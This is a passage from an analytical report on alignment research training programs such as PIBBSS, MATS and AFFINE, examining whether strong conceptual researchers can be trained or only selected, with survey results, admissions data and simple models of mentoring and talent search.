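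Kwa said that a year of trying had produced no impressive research, and Gillen and Barnett both called the project a failure by the standard of progress on alignment. Hebbar was more hopeful. He was still excited about a research direction he had started on in late June, and said he wouldn't have found it without Soares.

They were much more positive about what they had learned. Gillen said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Barnett could now explain why Soares would expect a given proposal to fail, and thought nobody could really learn to do this from MIRI's published work. Kwa had learned to think more concretely about cognition, which was the main skill Soares was trying to teach. But he pointed out that the whole field had found more concrete research directions in the same year, so he might have come to see the problem more clearly anyway.

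Kwa described Soares's method as having two steps. First, the researcher finds two intuitions that conflict, such as a feeling that something must be possible and a feeling that it can't be. Then they examine the conflict with philosophy, mathematics and computer science until it goes away or turns into a theory. The team practised on free will. Someone who drives past a cliff without swerving feels that they could have swerved, yet if the universe is deterministic they could not have. Kwa saw just an ambiguity in the word "could", not an exciting conflict. By the end he felt much more competent at the second step, but he never learned the first and didn't know how Soares did it.

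The first step is close to what this report has called finding or reframing a problem, so Kwa's experience is some evidence that a mentor can teach people to analyze a problem more easily than to find one. His teammate Gillen found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of what they had come to learn, and he thought they had succeeded quite often. Hebbar, another teammate, said he was naturally more comfortable than Kwa with problems that nobody has stated precisely. This may reflect a difference in aptitude, but Kwa also mentions that Hebbar and Gillen had more meetings with Soares, so they may just have had more training.

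One of Gillen's examples shows what success looked like. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn about the world without changing what its goal meant, so he gave it a Bayes net like those in ARC's vault example. Barnett pointed out that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. They changed the model and found that the agent would now have to predict its own future planning. Each of several further repairs exposed a new fault. By the end, Gillen understood why earlier theorists had worked on how an agent can reason about its future self, because he had run into the same problem without looking for it. He learned a lot from doing builder-breaker on his own ideas, but by his own account the insights were new only to the team.

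Kwa thought the practice had been too hard. He believed people learn a skill best when they succeed at least half the time, and the team succeeded far less often. They usually learned very little when they abandoned a direction. Secrecy also cut them off from criticism. Late in the project, an outside researcher pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

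They also had trouble disagreeing with Soares. Kwa said that Soares looked distressed when he thought they had misunderstood something, and that this taught them to voice less disagreement. Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't find promising. They began to understand what he wanted around June 2023, but by then it was too late. A three-month program would have ended well before then.

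Kwa left for work with better feedback. METR's staff profile *Thomas Kwa* records that he did interpretability research through MATS and then joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do. At the time of the conversation, Gillen planned to continue with conceptual problems, and Barnett was considering a switch to communication and politics. Kwa had come to believe that general research experience matters a great deal, and he advised anyone in a similar position to get a few years of it first.

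### Fellows who could already do research

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers who already have those years in fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature or society, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. It pairs them with alignment researchers for about three months, an approach close to acting on the transfer claim.

The first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, and four from brain science. The fellows read about AI risk for six weeks before the fellowship and then worked on a research project for twelve weeks.

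PIBBSS's organisers estimated afterwards that at least 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress on a promising line of research. They also thought the program had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, because many of them had known little or nothing about alignment before. If training includes bringing someone into the field, this is one of the better-supported claims of a training effect from any of these programs. A biologist who had barely heard of alignment would probably not have spent that summer on it otherwise. But a fellow could learn about alignment and start working on it without getting any better at research.

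The mentors seemed satisfied. Of the ten who answered a survey, eight called the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. The organisers were less happy with the amount of finished work. They suspected that academic fellows waited to write formal papers when they could have posted rougher ideas sooner. They also noticed that fellows with little research experience struggled more, and became less willing to admit people without graduate-level experience.

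They acted on both points the next year. *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) describes a 2023 fellowship with 18 fellows, who averaged about three more years of research experience than the first group. Fellows now spent six weeks working together in Prague, wrote three progress reports, and presented their projects at a public symposium. Nora and Dusan, who ran the program, were considerably more excited about the research than they had been in 2022, and believed the 2023 fellowship had also done better at moving people into AI risk work who would not have gone otherwise.

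They changed the intake and the program in the same year. More experienced fellows would probably have produced better work under the old format too, and the reports and shared office might have helped the earlier fellows. Keeping the admissions standard fixed for one year would have provided some evidence about the new format. PIBBSS went further in the same direction in 2024 and reported that more senior fellows had produced more complete and sophisticated research. That fits the transfer claim, but it is mostly a selection effect, because the fellows gained their seniority elsewhere.

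A handful of the 2023 fellows had no mentor, and Nora and Dusan thought this essentially worked well. They had allowed it only when the project was exciting and the fellow had already shown they could work independently. Their experience is good evidence that some people don't need a mentor for a summer, but we can't tell from it how many.

Some of the work was strictly theoretical. Martín Soto looked for a decision procedure with a list of desirable properties, found one that had many of them, and mapped out which properties conflict. One mentor reported learning two new theorems from a fellow. Another gave their fellow a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment, a forecast nobody can check yet. If the mentor was right, a single success could be worth more than the rest of the cohort combined, and an average over 18 people would be a poor measure of the program. The organisers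 suspect that much of the program's value comes from such rare cases.

Many of the fellows' other successes lay outside conceptual research. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked in 2023 on how the law of damages could make AI developers pay for the risks they create, and PIBBSS (2024) reports that Vox covered his paper. The report also prominently features a 2024 paper on how language models represent their uncertainty about what comes next. That paper is empirical research, since it took a framework from the physics of complex systems and supported it with experiments on networks. These may be excellent results for AI safety, but anyone trying to increase the number of theorists should count them separately, because a fellow who moves from neuroscience into interpretability doesn't add to that number.

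A newer program recruits for mathematics more directly. Principles of Intelligence's *Connecting scientists* describes a six-week residency in London run with Iliad, which also organises the theory conference that impressed Wentworth. It takes doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields, and pays them $6,000 to $15,000 depending on experience. These are close to the recruits Wentworth wants, but a proper test of his view would compare the physicists with equally experienced people from the fields he considers less useful.

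### Where MATS's alumni went

MATS had "theory" in its original name, and Wentworth's dozen scholars were in the program in 2022. It has done more than the other programs to find out what happens to participants later. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. The earliest alumni had finished about two years before, a more useful interval than the few weeks Shimi waited before scoring Refine.

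The 72 people who replied had gone on to different kinds of work. One described their job at MIRI as "prosaic agent foundations", roughly the theory of goal-directed systems applied to the kind of AI people build now. Another was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project at Imperial College. A postdoctoral researcher worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Three people who had completed the full program told MATS they were working or interning on AI capabilities, the research that makes AI systems more powerful.

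The 72 replies came from 46% of those eligible, so about 85 people didn't answer. Alumni who had left the field may well have been less likely to reply. If so, the survey overstates the share of alumni who stayed in alignment. Even a complete count wouldn't show how many would have stayed without MATS.

A later survey of MATS alumni received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025 (MATS, 2026). In explaining how MATS had affected them, 32 alumni cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills were the most common single answer, but alumni cited the other three combined more than twice as often, so their career success is weak evidence that MATS taught them to do research.

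In the same survey, 75% of the 20 respondents from one recent cohort had published something since MATS, compared with 33% of the 18 from a cohort about half a year later. The later cohort had had less time to publish, which probably explains most of the difference. Publications are also a doubtful measure for conceptual researchers, who often post their ideas on forums.

Participants' ratings of their own progress are a slightly more direct measure of conceptual skill. In the summer of 2023, Rocket and colleagues asked MATS scholars to compare their technical skills with what they would have gained from a different summer, and the average answer was 7.2 out of 10. Scholars rated their improvement at revising a research direction independently at 7.0. They gave 5.9 for developing a theory of change, an account of how their research would make AI safer. This rating depends most on conceptual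 thinking. The lower score may mean that MATS taught this skill less well, but the questions used different scales, and people may judge themselves more harshly on a vaguer skill.

Some alumni moved from research into policy. Aaron Scher did independent alignment research with MATS in the summer of 2023 and later supervised other people's interpretability research. According to MIRI, he now works on international coordination over AI, especially how countries could verify that others are keeping an agreement. He may be more useful there than he would have been as a theorist. Whether a program would list him as a success depends on whether it counts everyone who still works in AI safety or only theorists.

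### A month without required output

AFFINE's organisers think programs like these push people towards results too soon. They think a newcomer who has to show results after a few months will accept an existing framing of the problem, because nobody can reliably produce a new one that quickly. They also expect AI systems to improve faster at well-specified research than at deciding what to ask, which would make people who can find the right questions more valuable.

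The original proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, called for about 35 exceptional people. Thirty attended the program, which ran from late April to late May 2026 in a chateau in the Czech countryside. Most had a background in science, engineering or mathematics, and their knowledge of alignment varied. Because interest was high, AFFINE also offered an online version on the same dates.

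Participants learned mostly from each other. They used an app to list topics they would explain, and anyone could book a session. They also heard talks from established theorists and could ask mentors for individual advice. The organisers chose peer teaching partly because good mentors are scarce, and partly because they thought explaining an idea forces a person to rethink it. They also believed following a single mentor discourages the independence they wanted.

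The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted so they could do that. The organisers eventually dealt with this by telling participants outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory and should not expect to make significant headway on it in a month. Anyone who has spent years in school and applying for grants would probably react the same way, so other programs that promise freedom from assessment should expect this too.

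A month after the seminar, AFFINE asked participants whether they would recommend it, and they gave it 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. They were still in touch with 7.3 other participants on average. The ratings measure satisfaction and self-assessment. A participant who left with a detailed but mistaken picture of alignment could honestly give an 8.6, and a month is too soon to know the long-term effect on productivity. The number of contacts is harder to inflate, and suggests that the seminar built a network.

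The organisers don't put much weight on the figures either. They wrote that people who stare at such numbers for long enough start to "reward-hack" themselves, an AI term for scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to track. They wanted participants to think freely about the whole problem. They said they couldn't measure this but believed they had succeeded, and cited the number of whiteboards people had filled as a sign.

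The organisers have a point about metrics, because counting papers would push participants back towards the quick results AFFINE was trying to avoid. But full whiteboards only show that people were busy, and an outsider would want to check the organisers' belief that the ideas were good. Blind ratings of participants' ideas from before and after the program would have allowed that without requiring anyone to produce a result. Wentworth's summer also lacked such ratings.

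Several AFFINE participants turned out not to want research careers. They worked in governance or public communication, or hoped to, and the organisers at first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar. These participants later reported that AFFINE had been much more useful to them than events about governance, and the organisers now plan to invite people like them deliberately. As with PIBBSS, some of the benefit may therefore fall outside theory.

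The organisers want the next seminar to begin with the hard problems and why obvious approaches fail, and to include workshops on skills such as builder-breaker. Shimi reached a similar conclusion after Refine. They want fewer scheduled activities after that opening. In a funding application written about a month after the first seminar, AFFINE scheduled the second for January 2027. The organisers were also talking to PIBBSS about collaborating, and planned to study Wentworth's MATS program and MIRI's earlier workshops. They hoped to start a longer fellowship too. The original proposal had included eleven further months, for which they were still raising money in February 2026. A longer program would suit their theory better, since they believe the important work takes much more than a month.

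### Telling the programs' effects from their intake

A few of these results are hard to explain by selection alone. Many of the 2022 PIBBSS fellows arrived knowing little about alignment and left knowing a good deal more, and some changed careers. Barnett could predict Soares's objections after a year of talking to him, a skill he probably couldn't have learned anywhere else. Programs can therefore teach people about the alignment problem, pass on a mentor's way of seeing it, and bring in researchers who would otherwise have stayed in their own disciplines.

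None of the programs has shown that it made someone a strong conceptual researcher who would not have become one anyway. The best work came from people who already had years of training, such as the PIBBSS fellows. Members of the most careful attempt to teach beginners to find new problems disagreed at the end about whether they had learned to do it. These results are consistent with the transfer claim, but also with the skill taking longer than three months or a year to teach.

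None of these programs has published what happened to the applicants it rejected, blind ratings of participants' ideas from before and after the program, or a complete list of where its theory participants were several years later, including those who left the field. In 2022 a reader asked Shimi whether such statistics existed for MATS or other programs meant to produce conceptual researchers. Shimi knew of none, but guessed that MATS might have some. MATS has since published a lot about its alumni, but it breaks down its 2025 survey results by cohort, so the theorists are averaged in with everyone else.

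## How programs select and shape conceptual and empirical researchers

MATS staff distinguish between kinds of researcher when they decide whom to admit. They described three types in a May 2024 report on the people AI safety organisations wanted to hire. For that report, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for half an hour to two hours each.

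### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory with current experiments. The report's examples include Christiano and Turner. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but they choose which ones to run based on their own theoretical views. Iterators are experimenters who get results quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment, as Nanda and Olah do. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

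Connectors are only one kind of conceptual researcher. Yams and colleagues focused mainly on theory with a strong basis in experiment, and thought there were few jobs in theory unconnected to current AI systems.

In their view, Iterators are easy to identify from publication records and test scores. If two postdocs have spent the same time in academia and one has written substantially more papers of the same quality, that one is the better Iterator. If two applicants get the same score on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, the better one is whoever finished sooner. They found no similarly easy way to identify Connectors. A few interviewees thought CodeSignal or a measure of general intelligence would be enough, but the method with the most support was to have several experts talk with the person, usually over weeks. Often nobody notices a Connector's potential until the person is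 already contributing to the field.

The two types also develop differently. A program can produce a useful Iterator fairly quickly by giving someone with proven technical ability a problem and a supportive community. A Connector has to absorb a lot of existing work and argue about it regularly with a varied group of experts, most of whom are short of time and hard for a newcomer to meet. This can take years, with little to show along the way. Yams and colleagues also think Connectors are more likely than Iterators to get stuck on their first ideas, so they especially need people to argue with.

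On this account, people do learn to be Connectors, and the main obstacle is how much it takes to teach them. The report is less favourable to the transfer claim. Hiring Connectors from outside AI safety is nearly impossible, according to the report, because by far the best training for reasoning about AI safety is doing a lot of it. Wentworth would point to his physicists as a counterexample.

### Ninety percent of the way there

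Employers weren't asking for many Connectors. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's vision and wanted people to carry it out. Safety teams at the largest AI companies had a backlog of experiments to run. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants, and would rather see more proposals on a few established directions than many speculative new ones. In the comments on the report, one of its writers recalled that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

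A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem with the interviews, because an organisation with one research agenda has little room for someone with a different one, however good. There could therefore be few vacancies for Connectors even if the field badly needed new ideas. The writer replied that they had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations.

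MATS decided to favour Iterators because they were comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. Its staff expected experienced Iterators to often do well in roles suited to Connectors too. If so, experimental work could train conceptual researchers. But the staff offered little evidence beyond the example of Ethan Perez, an Iterator who they said had arguably developed good research taste through experiments.

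They also preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". The research phase lasted ten weeks, but they said most people need years to learn to contribute to the field. If the skills take four years to learn, ten weeks is about 5% of that time.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Haimes in a podcast interview that MATS picks the best people rather than those who would gain the most from the program. He wants fellows who will soon lead research themselves, because he thinks the field's main bottleneck is a lack of mentors.

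This policy can make a program look better at training than it is. Suppose a program raises Dana's chance of becoming a strong researcher from 80% to 85%, and Eli's from 5% to 25%. A program that admits people like Dana will have an 85% success rate, while one that admits people like Eli will have only a 25% success rate but add four times as many strong researchers. Kidd may still be right to choose Dana if she will start mentoring others years before Eli could. But choosing people like Dana makes MATS's success rate very weak evidence about whether people can learn the skill.

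For Connectors, yams and colleagues recommended a program more like a residency than a bootcamp. They thought Connectors need regular contact with good researchers and gain little from standardised teaching, and that judging them by short-term output harms their development. AFFINE later went further and required no output at all.

MATS had previously tried to teach some conceptual methods directly, through a curriculum it described in 2023 that included builder-breaker and exercises in breaking down a problem as if time and computing power were unlimited. By 2024 its staff planned to run fewer seminars, because they had noticed that participants valued seminars less when they had to attend, and that attendance at optional ones fell as people became absorbed in their projects. Participants in the winter 2023–24 program rated their own improvement on a ten-point scale for Rocket, Vaughan and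 colleagues. They reported gaining 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge and 1.53 in technical depth, but 1.35 in research taste and 1.25 in constructing a theory of change. The differences are small and the ratings are subjective, but they are what one would expect if a short program improves knowledge more than judgement.

### What employers wanted by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for a follow-up report by MATS. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most interviewees expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily work of running experiments.

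This forecast is hard to compare with the 2024 findings because the later report describes Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, a much higher standard than the earlier one of linking theory with experiment. In the comments, the author said that AI companies were looking for something like a Connector and an Iterator in one person, or at least an Iterator with extremely good taste. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the author said they hadn't formally checked and suggested looking again in two years.

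The follow-up report calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Automation could make it even harder. According to the 2024 report, Iterators develop taste by running a large number of experiments, and many begin with simple ones they have only heard are useful. The organisations interviewed in 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They also said experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed code badly, while junior engineers often accept it. If AI systems run the simple experiments, newcomers will need another way to learn which experiments are worth running.

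### How many places are there for theorists?

According to MATS, its summer 2026 program was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* comes closest to counting the program's theorists. It is part of an unsigned analysis of admissions data on a website separate from MATS's own. For each broad area of research, it lists how many applicants expressed interest, how many of them at least one mentor or research group ranked as someone they would take, and how many received an offer.

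| Area of interest | Applied | Ranked | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 |
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 147 | 107 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 189 | 126 |

Applicants could choose several areas, so some of the 36 may have worked on experiments. Only 29% of those who received an offer had expressed interest in theory, and the share who went on to work on it was probably lower.

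Applicants interested in theory were slightly more likely to be ranked than those interested in empirical research (11% versus 9%). But 52% of the ranked theory applicants were put on the waiting list, compared with 27% for empirical research. One explanation is that MATS had more acceptable theorists than places for them, which would mean it was short of mentors rather than talent. Mentors may also have ranked the theory applicants lower because they were weaker, and the overlap between areas makes it hard to tell.

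Theory looks similarly small in the plans for winter 2027. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists six streams (mentors or groups with a shared research agenda) under theory and 34 under empirical research. Four of the six theory streams are also listed under empirical research, and the other two are ARC's and alignment researcher Richard Ngo's. Streams take different numbers of fellows, so these counts don't give the share of people working on theory.

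Much of this theory is mathematical. MATS looks for deep mathematical maturity in applicants to the theory track. ARC wants fellows with a strong mathematical background. In summer 2026, a mentor in agent foundations told applicants that their fit would be roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill:

fit ∝ P × M

If each skill were rated out of ten and the two ratings multiplied, someone with 5 in both philosophy and mathematics would score 25, while someone with 9 in philosophy and 2 in mathematics would score 18. The mentor said that people with only one skill might still be an acceptable fit. But those without mathematics would probably struggle to produce or check proofs, and those without philosophy might not see which theorems were interesting. Someone whose only strength is argument would have few places to apply.

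### Alice and Bob meet a deadline

A program's length and deadlines affect what kind of researchers its participants become. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines two researchers, Alice, who gives up on the latent-knowledge problem, and Bob, whom funders keep paying to work on debate. Wentworth explains that funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but can hardly measure how much it helps humanity survive.

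This process can make conceptual ability look rare even when it isn't. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 equally able ones on easier problems. After each grant ends, 20% of the people working on hard problems and 70% of the others get another grant. After two rounds, only 2 people are still working on hard problems, compared with about 25 on easier ones. An observer might wrongly conclude that almost nobody has the aptitude for hard problems.

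Most MATS fellows stay beyond the program's main phase, which lasts 10 to 12 weeks. During that phase, fellows usually write a research plan and later present their work. MATS (2026) reports that about 75% then continue for another 6 to 12 months, and that this extension makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program. MATS decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and presentation. In recent cohorts, it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for the extension.

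A conceptual researcher could therefore get an extension by explaining clearly why an approach fails, if the reviewers value that. But Alice might never apply, because she has decided she is making no progress. She would need a mentor who could tell her whether several months without progress are normal for her problem or a good reason to leave it.

Mentors also affect how much practice fellows get at choosing problems. In one interpretability stream in summer 2026, the mentor said he found it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. In a larger stream, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects, fellows tried some for about a week, and whoever had pitched a project usually became its primary mentor. Both approaches are sensible ways to get an experiment finished in three months, but they let a fellow do very well without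 having to find a problem of their own.

Choosing tractable problems can still be sensible, as one of Wentworth's critics argued. If solving Alice's problem would be worth 100 times as much as solving Bob's, but Bob is 1,000 times as likely to succeed, Bob's work has ten times the expected value. Alice would be right to leave, and funders right to keep paying Bob.

Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck. If Bob's result would not help make a very capable AI system safe, his high chance of success is worth nothing. The calculation also depends on how many people already work on each problem. A reader of the 2024 talent report suggested that a hundred interpretability researchers may already have taken most of the easy opportunities. One of the report's writers replied that so much work remained that each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 further Iterators,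 given enough managers and money. If that is right, the case for adding another Bob is strong, but it weakens as the field grows.

### Ten people in a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a program and 10 of them would become strong conceptual researchers if admitted. The program has a test that correctly passes 70% of those 10 and wrongly passes 10% of everyone else. It admits 7 of the strong people and 99 others:

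7 / (7 + 99) ≈ 6.6%

This is a good test by most standards, since the people admitted are almost seven times as likely as a random applicant to become strong researchers. Even so, about 14 of every 15 people admitted won't, and the program turns away 3 of the 10 applicants who would.

The result depends heavily on how rare the ability is. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants would become strong, the same test would admit 70 of them and 90 others, so 44% of those admitted would be strong. The people who most want to rely on selection think the ability is very rare, but if they are right, selection is also hardest.

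The program could give the 106 people a second test that is equally accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first's. About 15 would pass, 5 of them strong. That is a much better ratio, but the program would have lost half of the strong people it started with. If both tests tend to be wrong about the same people, as interviews with two researchers from the same school might be, the second test improves the ratio less.

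Whether to use the second test depends on how much a strong researcher is worth. Without it, the program admits about 91 more people and gains 2 more strong researchers, which is more than 40 extra places for each one. Rocket and colleagues preferred to risk rejecting a strong participant over admitting a weak one, because most mentors would otherwise have spent their mentoring time on their own research. That preference makes sense when each fellow needs an hour or more of an expert's time every week. It makes less sense for conceptual research if one exceptional person can matter more than the rest of a cohort, and if some fellows can work for a summer without a mentor.

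### What the tests measure

Program organizers don't know in advance how accurate their tests are, and even the best ways of assessing job candidates tend to predict performance only moderately well. The most detailed data on alignment programs come from the unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026), which covers five cohorts of applicants. It compares four cohorts' applications with the ratings mentors later gave the people admitted.

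A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher CodeSignal score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But in three cohorts, the scores of those admitted had almost no correlation with their mentors' ratings. This counts against the idea that Iterators are easy to identify, because the 2024 report had recommended using both the score and the speed on this test.

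The finding is weaker than it looks, because nobody rated the applicants whom MATS rejected. When a program admits people partly on a test, those admitted have similar scores, and any correlation among them shrinks. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is roughly

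r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.3 and u = 0.5, r′ is only about 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a cohort of 60. Rocket and colleagues report that 40% of the people admitted in the winter of 2023–24 had perfect scores, so the test couldn't distinguish among them. Those who got in with low scores presumably had other strengths, which would reduce the correlation further. CodeSignal may therefore still be useful for rejecting people who can't program, even if it can't pick out the best of those who can.

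The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. In three successive cohorts, everything the analysis could measure about the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The average rating hardly changed over four cohorts, although MATS partly centralised its selection for the last of them. According to the analysis, a better selection process alone won't bring dramatic improvements, and the applicant pool matters more. However, mentors may have judged fellows against others in the same cohort, in which case the average would have stayed the same even if fellows got better.

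Another problem with using the ratings to identify conceptual talent is that mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation. A mentor who liked a fellow's work tended to give high marks for everything, so even a test that predicted these ratings perfectly might be a poor measure of whether someone can find a new problem.

A program also builds its idea of a good researcher into its scoring. For empirical applicants in summer 2026, MATS weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. It multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the work they were applying for. An outsider who scored 9 out of 10 for research and 6 for the rest would get 5.7, less than the 6.0 for an insider who scored 6 on everything. This discount may be reasonable for people who have to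 run experiments within weeks. A program that scored theorists this way would often reject the philosophers and biologists whom PIBBSS looks for.

Labenz reports in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that applicants to MATS in practice need some tangible research output. Such output is fair evidence that a person can finish projects, but a conceptual researcher may spend a year discovering that an approach fails and have only a forum post to show for it.

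### Conversations, trials, references and contests

Interviews seem better suited to assessing conceptual ability, because an interviewer can raise an objection and see how the applicant responds. One person interviewed for the 2024 report thought MATS should interview everyone who passes a first screen if it wants Connectors, and that this would be cheaper and more accurate than tests. But having several experts talk to each person over some weeks would take a lot of time. If three experts each spent four hours with each of the 106 people in the invented example, they would need 1,272 hours, or about 32 full-time weeks. The experts would also judge by their own taste, and those who framed the field's central problem may think an applicant who disagrees with their framing is confused.

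A work trial lets programs rely less on this conversation and more on what applicants do. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda put 30 applicants through a month of remote training that ended with a research sprint, and 10 went on to the main program. Kidd told Haimes that Nanda's roughly ten-hour work test is extremely good at picking out very good people. This is Kidd's impression, but Nanda works in interpretability, where an applicant can run an experiment and learn something from it in ten hours. A good applicant who spent that time on the latent-knowledge problem might only produce a proposal that others have already refuted.

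Longer trials don't fully solve this. Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some also wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. These views are compatible because employers want to learn different things. An employer can learn in four weeks whether someone works well within the organisation's existing plans, which is most of what a team hiring Iterators needs to know. A team hiring Connectors has much more need to know whether they can choose a direction without help, which employers say even three months may not reveal.

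Employers therefore rely on people who have watched the candidate for longer. In the 2025 interviews, the main hiring signal was a reference from someone who had worked with the candidate and whose judgement the employer trusted. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. At the admissions stage, the unsigned analysis found that references from AI safety organisations were only modestly associated with better mentor ratings and added little beyond the rest of the application.

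References work best for people who are already known. A gifted person who lives far from any alignment group has nobody to write one. A conceptual researcher who disagrees with the established people in the field may not get a good one even after working with them. The 2025 report suggests that mentors fill in a standard evaluation covering taste, speed, communication and independence. Mentors' ratings of different qualities are closely correlated, so such a form might mostly record how much the mentor liked the fellow. It would be more informative if mentors also had to describe a decision the fellow made alone and its result.

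An open contest avoids the need for references, since anyone can enter and judges can assess the work without knowing who wrote it. ARC held one in 2022 for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge. The problem was unusually well suited to a contest, because ARC had published its own failed attempts and the judges could use the builder-breaker game to look for a counterexample to each entry. A newcomer with a good new proposal could show ability that wasn't visible on a CV. But ARC had already found the problem, explained why it mattered and chosen the standard for a solution. Entrants needed to be good at building proposals, and could do well without showing that they could find such a problem themselves. To test that ability, a contest would have to reward new problems, and the judges would have to agree on which ones matter.

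## What each answer implies for expanding theory headcount

A funder can easily raise theory headcount by opening more program places, but adding strong researchers is harder. The funder could pay mentors, search more widely for talent, or hire people away from other fields. Which of these helps most depends on whether strong conceptual researchers can be trained or only found, because that determines what limits their number.

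### If mentors can teach it

If most able entrants can learn to do conceptual research well, the limits are mentors and time. Suppose the field has 20 mentors, each mentor takes on 2 new trainees a year, and 1 trainee in 10 becomes a strong researcher:

20 × 2 × 0.1 = 4 strong researchers a year

If newcomers need the five years that Wentworth once guessed, the first 4 strong researchers arrive after five years. If training saves three of those years, as he estimated for his MATS scholars, they arrive after two. Either way, 4 more arrive each year after that. After ten years, the slow program has produced 24 strong researchers and the fast one 36.

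The gap widens if the new researchers become mentors. If each takes on 2 trainees a year as soon as they finish, and nobody leaves the field, the slow program's total rises only from 24 to about 25, because most of the extra trainees are still learning when the ten years end. The fast program's total rises from 36 to about 64. Saving three years is therefore worth much more in a field short of mentors, provided people who have just become strong researchers can also teach.

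Mentors may not have the time. In MATS's theory track, a mentor in agent foundations offers each fellow a weekly hour alone plus a two-hour group meeting. Fellows at ARC get at least an hour a week with their mentor, and two or three hours is not uncommon. At three hours per trainee, a mentor would spend 30 hours a week on the slow program's ten concurrent trainees, or 12 hours on the fast program's four.

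Since only one trainee in ten succeeds, each success in the slow program takes 7,500 hours of mentoring (10 trainees × 3 hours × 50 weeks × 5 years), or nearly four years of full-time work. If the mentor is also a strong researcher, that is a lot of research time to give up, although the new researcher may go on working for decades. Trainees probably need less attention after the first year, and a program in which they teach each other, as at AFFINE, would take less of the mentors' time.

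The threshold claim also limits how many people a program can train. If only 1 applicant in 100 has enough aptitude to learn, a program needs 4,000 applicants a year to fill 40 places with people it can teach, even if it never misjudges anyone. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for all kinds of research in summer 2026.

### If programs can only find them

If strong researchers can only be found, the number an organization can hire depends on how many candidates it considers and how well it judges them. How much a wider search helps depends on how ability is distributed.

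Economists often describe large fortunes with a Pareto distribution, in which a few people have vastly more than everyone else. If ability follows one, the chance that a person's ability exceeds x is (m/x)^a. Here m is the lowest level anyone has, and a is the tail exponent, which is smaller when extreme cases are more common. The best of N people is roughly a one-in-N person, so setting the chance equal to 1/N gives

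x = m × N^(1/a)

If ability follows a power law with tail exponent a above 1, the expected ability of the best person among N grows in proportion to N^(1/a) when N is large. Doubling the number of people therefore multiplies it by 2^(1/a), which is about 1.9 when a is 1.1 and 1.3 when a is 3. If ability instead follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, doubling the search from 100 people to 200 raises the expected best only from about 2.5 to 2.75 standard deviations above the average.

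The search for alignment researchers has grown much more than that. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. The table shows how the expected ability of the best candidate would change if a pool of 100 doubled or grew twentyfold, assuming the extra people are as able on average as the first 100.

| Distribution of ability | From 100 people to 200 | From 100 people to 2,000 |
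|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | multiplied by 1.9 | multiplied by 15 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | multiplied by 1.3 | multiplied by 2.7 |
| Normal | 2.5 to 2.75 standard deviations | 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations |

Nobody has measured which distribution applies to conceptual alignment research. The closest available measurement is Q, the stable personal factor in physicists' citations. If conceptual researchers varied as much as those physicists did, searching twice as many people would raise the expected ability of the best one found by only a little more than a tenth. But those physicists had all stayed in research for twenty years, so people in general may vary more.

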